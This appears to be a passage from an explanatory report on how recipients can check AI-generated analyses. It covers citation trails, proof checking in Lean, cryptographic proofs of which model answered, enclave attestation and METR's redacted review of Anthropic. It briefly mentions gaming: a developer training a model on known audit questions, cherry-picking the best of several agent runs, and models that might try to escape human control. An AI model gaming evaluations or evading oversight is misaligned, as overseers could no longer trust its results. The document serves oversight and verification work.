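### Sources that shaped the answer without a citation

Accurate citations may not show everything that influenced a model's answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a model ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. The researchers then removed each document in turn and had the model answer again. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents noticeably changed the output.

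This is one example from a small model, and the method exaggerates the effect. It measures changes in wording, so a rephrased answer can count as influence even if its meaning is the same. It also sets the threshold for "influential" near the middle of the ten scores, so around half the documents will usually pass. The researchers skipped this part of the test in the full run of 7,405 questions because it would have needed 11 answers per question. The example shows that such a gap can occur, but not how common it is.

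The gap does not matter for many purposes. An official can read the cited evaluation and check that it supports the claim, whatever else the agent read. Uncited influences matter more when somebody may be trying to steer the report. A training company could publish a web page that leads the agent to favour its courses, and the page might never be cited. To detect this, the council would need a list of everything the agent retrieved.

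### Traceable does not mean true

*Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes Data2Story, a system that turns a dataset into an illustrated article. One of its agents, the Inspector, links statements, charts and images to a line of code or an outside source. The researchers compared 18 of its articles with published articles that people, including journalists at The Economist, had written from the same data. A checking program from a different company was able to trace 93% of the claims in the AI articles and 25% of those in the human ones.

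Lin and colleagues warn that these figures measure whether a claim has a trail that a machine can check, not whether the claim is correct. The comparison also favours Data2Story, because only Data2Story supplied a record of its work. The checker had the original data for both sets of articles, but had to guess how the human writers had reached each number.

Some of the journalists' claims could never have had such a trail. In an article on repair cafés, where volunteers mend broken goods, the journalist learned from people who do repairs that manufacturers make products hard to repair by withholding diagnostic tools and parts. Data2Story had only the table, so it could rank the items that volunteers fixed but could not explain why others stayed broken. If a council insisted on a machine-readable source for every sentence, it might lose the interviews with trainees that explain why a scheme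 worked.

Data2Story also left out useful context. The Economist had compared the influence of football managers with that of star players, and found that a star could add ten points a season while managers rarely added more than two. Data2Story's chart showed only the managers. Even if every point on the chart were traceable, readers would still lack the comparison they need to interpret the numbers.

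### What a trail catches and misses

If Deloitte had linked each finding in its Australian review to the evidence, readers could have seen which findings depended on an invented source.

A wrong denominator is harder to catch. Suppose 500 people enrolled in the council's training scheme and 300 finished. Earnings rose by an average of 8% among those who finished and did not change among those who dropped out, so the average rise for everyone who enrolled was 4.8%. The sentence "participants' earnings rose by 8%" would still trace to a calculation on real data. The only clue is a line of code that removes the 200 people who dropped out before the calculation. A programmer reading the code will see that line but may not know that the council pays for everyone who enrols.

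A reader cannot tell from the report that a study was omitted. If five evaluations of similar schemes exist and the agent found only the three favourable ones, each citation may be accurate. The council would have to search for other evaluations itself or ask someone who knows the field. Trails can also leave out abandoned analyses. VeriGraph's final record keeps only the steps that lead to the submitted claims, so if the agent had tried 99 other analyses first, a reader would not learn of them from it.

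### Who follows the links

A detailed trail may do harm if nobody follows the links, because it makes a report look more trustworthy. Faizan and Alharthi warn that users may treat a detailed trail as proof that the answer is correct. Ordinary readers may also find it hard to read. Of the 53 people who reviewed the articles for Lin and colleagues, 66% found the Inspector helpful, but 25% found it distracting, mainly because the trails were dense and complicated.

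Software can do much of the routine checking. The method in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), for example, extracts each claim and its citation from a report, fetches the source and scores how well the two match. But such checkers make mistakes. In a test of only 50 sentences, the one used by Hirsch and colleagues agreed with human reviewers on 76%. Because models often make the same mistakes as each other, a recipient should test a checker on some claims that people have already checked.

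*CompareDR* (2026) gives an AI checker instructions that a human could also follow. The checker must judge whether the cited source supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. It must not excuse a bad citation because another source supports the claim. It must keep the original denominator, dates and conditions, and must not treat a source it failed to open as evidence against the claim.

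The council can limit its checks to the dozen claims that matter most to the funding decision. At five minutes each, these would take an official an hour. For the 8% figure, the official should read the source or code with someone who knows how the scheme ran. The supplier's staff can make the same checks before delivery, but they have an interest in finding nothing wrong.

### When the data must stay hidden

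Often the recipient isn't allowed to open the last link. The earnings records behind the 8% figure, for example, may be confidential tax data. The supplier could still share the code, the number of people remaining after each step, and the totals behind each percentage. With these, the council could discover the missing 200 people and check figures against each other, as with the payment disputes. The council could also run the code on made-up records. If it invents 100 trainees whose earnings rise by exactly 5%, the code should return 5%.

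Even these details can expose private information. If the trail shows how much one trainee in a village earned, the neighbours may know who it is. A supplier may therefore have to merge or withhold small groups, and a reader cannot tell from the gaps whether the supplier was protecting privacy or hiding a weak result.

Linking each claim to its evidence would not show that the confidential records are genuine. Surgisphere could have run correct code on invented patients and linked every sentence in its papers to a calculation. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular program ran on a file while keeping the file secret, but someone independent of the data supplier would still have to confirm that the people in the file exist.

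## Checking a result without seeing how it was produced

The council may never see the tax records behind the 8% figure or its supplier's model, but it can still ask for evidence that does not require access to either. Four methods can supply this evidence, and each requires the council to trust something different.

| Method | What gets checked | What can stay secret | What the recipient must still trust |
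|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Every step from the axioms to a mathematical statement | How the author found the proof | The checking program, and the match between the formal statement and the claim |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model gave this output for this input | The model | The proof system, the software that checks the proof, and the input |
| Secure hardware | That a known program ran on particular data | The data, the model or both | The chip's maker and whoever can physically reach the chip |
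| Confidential inspection | Whatever the supplier lets the inspector examine | Whatever the inspector may not publish | The inspector's competence and independence |

### Machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by a model it had not released. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Mathematicians who advised the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

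Someone still had to check which results were right. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, much like the one Hardwig saw in physics, because no researcher can personally verify everything that others prove. The Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts (roughly 325) came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI warned that results without such code might contain errors.

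In Lean, an author writes both the statement and its proof as code. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier step. Take the claim that the sum of two even integers is even. An integer *n* is even if there is an integer *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. If *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, the proof has to supply a suitable *k* for *a* + *b*, and *r* + *s* works. The kernel confirms that *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*) by applying the rules of arithmetic one at a time. If the author had supplied *r* − *s* by a sign error, the right-hand side would equal *a* − *b*, and the kernel would reject the proof.

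Lean also has large programs that search for proofs. Bugs in these programs do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever they find. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, notes in the talk *Lean* that users can also export a proof and have separate software check it.

The author's reliability therefore doesn't matter, because a proof from a language model has to pass the same test as one from a famous professor. De Moura gives the example of two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, who solved a problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. Even the people who run the check don't need to follow the whole argument. Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about a difficult theorem of his, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it without fully understanding the proof.

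A proof found after a thousand failed attempts is also as good as one found on the first try, but the same isn't true of a convenient report from an AI analyst's hundredth run.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the text says. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, which most readers would call false. An author might also prove a theorem about objects that satisfy contradictory conditions. Such a theorem is true only because no such objects exist. Lean also lets an author add an axiom or use a placeholder for a missing part of the proof, so a reader should have Lean list everything the proof assumes.

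Reading a statement takes much less work than reading a proof, though for advanced mathematics it still requires an expert. Definitions from Lean's shared library are safer than new ones, because many mathematicians have already used them and would probably have noticed a mistake.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that two others used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The kernel would have rejected a faithful formal version of the faulty argument. The withdrawals, 0.4% of the release, don't provide an estimate of the error rate because nobody can have read all the manuscripts in a day.

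The quick withdrawal fits what an OpenAI spokesperson told a reporter about an earlier release in August, that the company took responsibility for the correctness of its results. But Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) was about academic norms. Lean does not test these, so a paper whose proof is correct can still fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses.

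Lean could help the council a little. A programmer could use it to prove that the supplier's code averages earnings over everyone who enrolled, which would rule out the possibility that it omits the 200 people who dropped out. No proof could show that the earnings records are accurate or that the agent compared the trainees with a fair comparison group.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Users of a commercial AI service can't tell which model answered their question. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a provider could quietly use a cheaper model, or an intruder could alter the reply. An evaluator also can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get.

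Cryptographers have a way to settle this without revealing the model. Call the model's internal numbers, its weights, *w*, the question *x* and the answer *y*. The method has three steps:

1. **Commitment.** The supplier publishes a short string *C* calculated from *w* and some random numbers. Nobody can work out *w* from *C*, and the supplier cannot later find different weights that fit the same *C*.
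2. **Proof.** The supplier runs the model on *x* to get *y*, and calculates a proof *π* that the weights behind *C* turn *x* into *y*.
3. **Verification.** The recipient runs a public program on *C*, *x*, *y* and *π*, which accepts or rejects the claim.

A good proof system accepts every true claim and has a negligible chance of accepting a false one. It is zero-knowledge if the proof also reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

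A toy example shows how a recipient can check a calculation that uses secret numbers. Suppose a lender buys scores from an agency whose formula is *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with secret weights *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 4. Everyone agrees to work with powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

- The agency commits to its weights by publishing the remainders of 5³ = 125 and 5⁴ = 625, which are 10 and 4.
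- An applicant has *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1. The agency reports a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.
- The lender combines the published numbers in the same proportions, 10² × 4¹ = 400, which leaves a remainder of 9. It then calculates 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, which also leaves 9, so it accepts the score.

The remainders match because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so (5³)² × 5⁴ = 5¹⁰. If the agency had reported 11, the lender would have calculated 5¹¹, got a remainder of 22 and rejected the score. With numbers this small, the lender could find the weights by trying every power of 5. Real systems use numbers far too large for this search and mix random values into the commitment.

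The toy example needs no separate proof *π* because its score is a weighted sum. A language model also performs steps that are not sums, so its supplier has to send a proof. Proof systems commonly turn the computation into equations between polynomials, which the verifier tests at a random point that the supplier could not predict. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false equation has less than one chance in 10³² of passing.

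The cost used to limit this method to fairly small models. The developers of a system called zkLLM reported in 2024 that they could prove an output of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, needed less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a model with only about a tenth of a billion parameters. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026, works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Pogorelec reports these costs:

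| Step | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier commits to the model | Once per model | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Supplier proves a response | Every request | One H100 graphics processor handles about 110 tokens per second |
| Recipient downloads the commitment | Once per model | 6.5 MB |
| Recipient downloads a proof | Every request | About 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
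| Recipient checks the proof | Every request | About 17 seconds, or 21 on a single processor thread |

An ordinary office can afford to check a proof, but producing one is expensive for the supplier. When producing proofs, each graphics processor did about 1/72 as much work as in a fast conventional set-up, and 1/94 as much at the heaviest load tested. A run by one of the AI analysts that Miao and colleagues studied cost about $1.68, so proving every model response in it might raise the cost to about $120. A council could pay that for the run behind a major funding decision, but a company with millions of chatbot users could not afford to prove every reply.

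FlashProve's users also have to trust its software. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol works and to write a slow reference verifier, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The part that creates proofs has no formal verification. A bug there should not get a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could leak the supplier's weights.

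A proof of this kind shows that a computation took place, but the result can still be wrong. Even if Epic had proved that every sepsis score came from its genuine model, the scores would still have missed two thirds of Michigan's sepsis cases. However, if a supplier commits to a model before an evaluation and proves that its answers to the test questions came from that model, customers can later confirm that they are using the version the evaluator tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also suggests that governments could use such proofs to check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

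A supplier could also run the agent ten times and deliver only the most convenient report, with a valid proof attached. The council could prevent this by fixing in advance the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. An agent that reports on earnings also runs code and reads files. The proof covers only the model's replies, so the supplier would need other proofs or a different method for these steps.

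### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, often called an enclave, whose memory the machine's owner cannot normally read. They can also give outsiders a signed statement identifying the program inside, a process called attestation.

Suppose the tax authority will not show the earnings records to anyone, and the supplier will not show its analysis program to the council. They agree that an independent programmer will read the program and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The supplier then loads the program into an enclave. The tax authority sends the enclave's chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns that number and the program's hash, both signed with a secret key that only the chip should hold. The random number stops the supplier from reusing an old signed reply.

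The tax authority checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, and the hash against the programmer's hash. If both match, it sends the records encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The program calculates the average rise in earnings and outputs that figure with a hash of the records. The council learns that the approved program produced the 8% from those records, and neither the council nor the supplier sees anybody's earnings.

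Confidential computing slows a model far less than producing a cryptographic proof does. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. The delay came mainly from moving encrypted data in and out of the processor.

Attestation gives weaker protection than a cryptographic proof, which relies on mathematics, because it depends on a company having built the chip properly and kept its signing keys safe. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to learn secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as timing or memory use. Physical access is a greater danger. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a computer's memory, to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines.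 Someone with such a key can run any program and forge the signed statement.

This matters most when the recipient distrusts the party that owns the machine. In the council's case, the supplier would keep the machine in its own building. The tax authority could reduce the risk by requiring a machine that a third party hosts and guards, but it would then have to trust that third party.

Trials for AI audits have been small. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1 models inside an enclave. Neither the developer's model nor the auditor's test questions had to be revealed to the other party. Keeping the questions secret is useful because a developer who knows them can train a model to pass. The nonprofit OpenMined tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, using a public model and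 public data as stand-ins for secret ones. These trials showed that the parties could run an audit this way, but did not test whether it would withstand a developer who wanted to cheat.

An enclave will run a bad analysis exactly as written, so the independent programmer who approves the code has to look for mistakes in the method as well as for tampering.

### An inspector inside Anthropic

A human inspector can examine things that are hard to check with a program, such as staff interviews, forecasts and half-finished experiments, but readers then have to trust the inspector.

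Anthropic gave such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The Surgisphere reviewers had asked for much less access and received none. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

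METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

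METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on what was missing. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing items included estimates of progress in algorithms and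 details of possible bottlenecks.

### What a reader can conclude from METR's report

The public part of the report includes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores, on a scale that combines the results of many tests, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analytic choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader can conclude from these numbers alone that progress has probably accelerated, but not that it has doubled.

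To be confident in the doubling, a reader has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it may not have been unanimous. A second inspector with the same access might have reached a different number, as research teams do when they analyse the same data.

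The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when progress becomes, or is expected to become, twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

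METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have discovered the difference in wording. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

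The August comparison is a good reason to take METR seriously. METR needs Anthropic's goodwill for its next assessment, so it had little to gain from publishing that Anthropic had understated something. METR has warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds no power that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. One member of the assessment team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review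 the person's work.

These objections are strongest where METR could not choose what to look at. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The report therefore gives readers no basis for judging that division. An inspector may also miss a file that the company does not mention. After an earlier review of Anthropic, in 2025, METR admitted that its own practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

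Redaction alone is not evidence of concealment. In that earlier review, METR (2025) found the company's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked, which only someone who had seen the missing passages could judge. In the 2026 assessment, METR told readers how much evidence was missing and what kind, so they can discount the conclusion accordingly.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, has a broader objection. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing them because everyone knows the rules the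 accountant applied. METR had to devise much of its method as it went, so readers need to see more of the reasoning than they would in a financial audit.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the hidden evidence without publishing it, much as the Food and Drug Administration reads patients' records from drug trials. They would also have a power that METR lacks, because Anthropic could not simply end a review it had come to dislike.

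A council that hires an inspector is in a better position than METR's readers, because it can set the terms before it pays for the report. It can choose the inspector, list the questions in the contract, and require the inspector to name any check that the supplier refused. If the supplier wants to mark passages as secret, the council can agree on the condition that the inspector may still describe what kind of evidence they contain and say whether the 8% figure depends on them.
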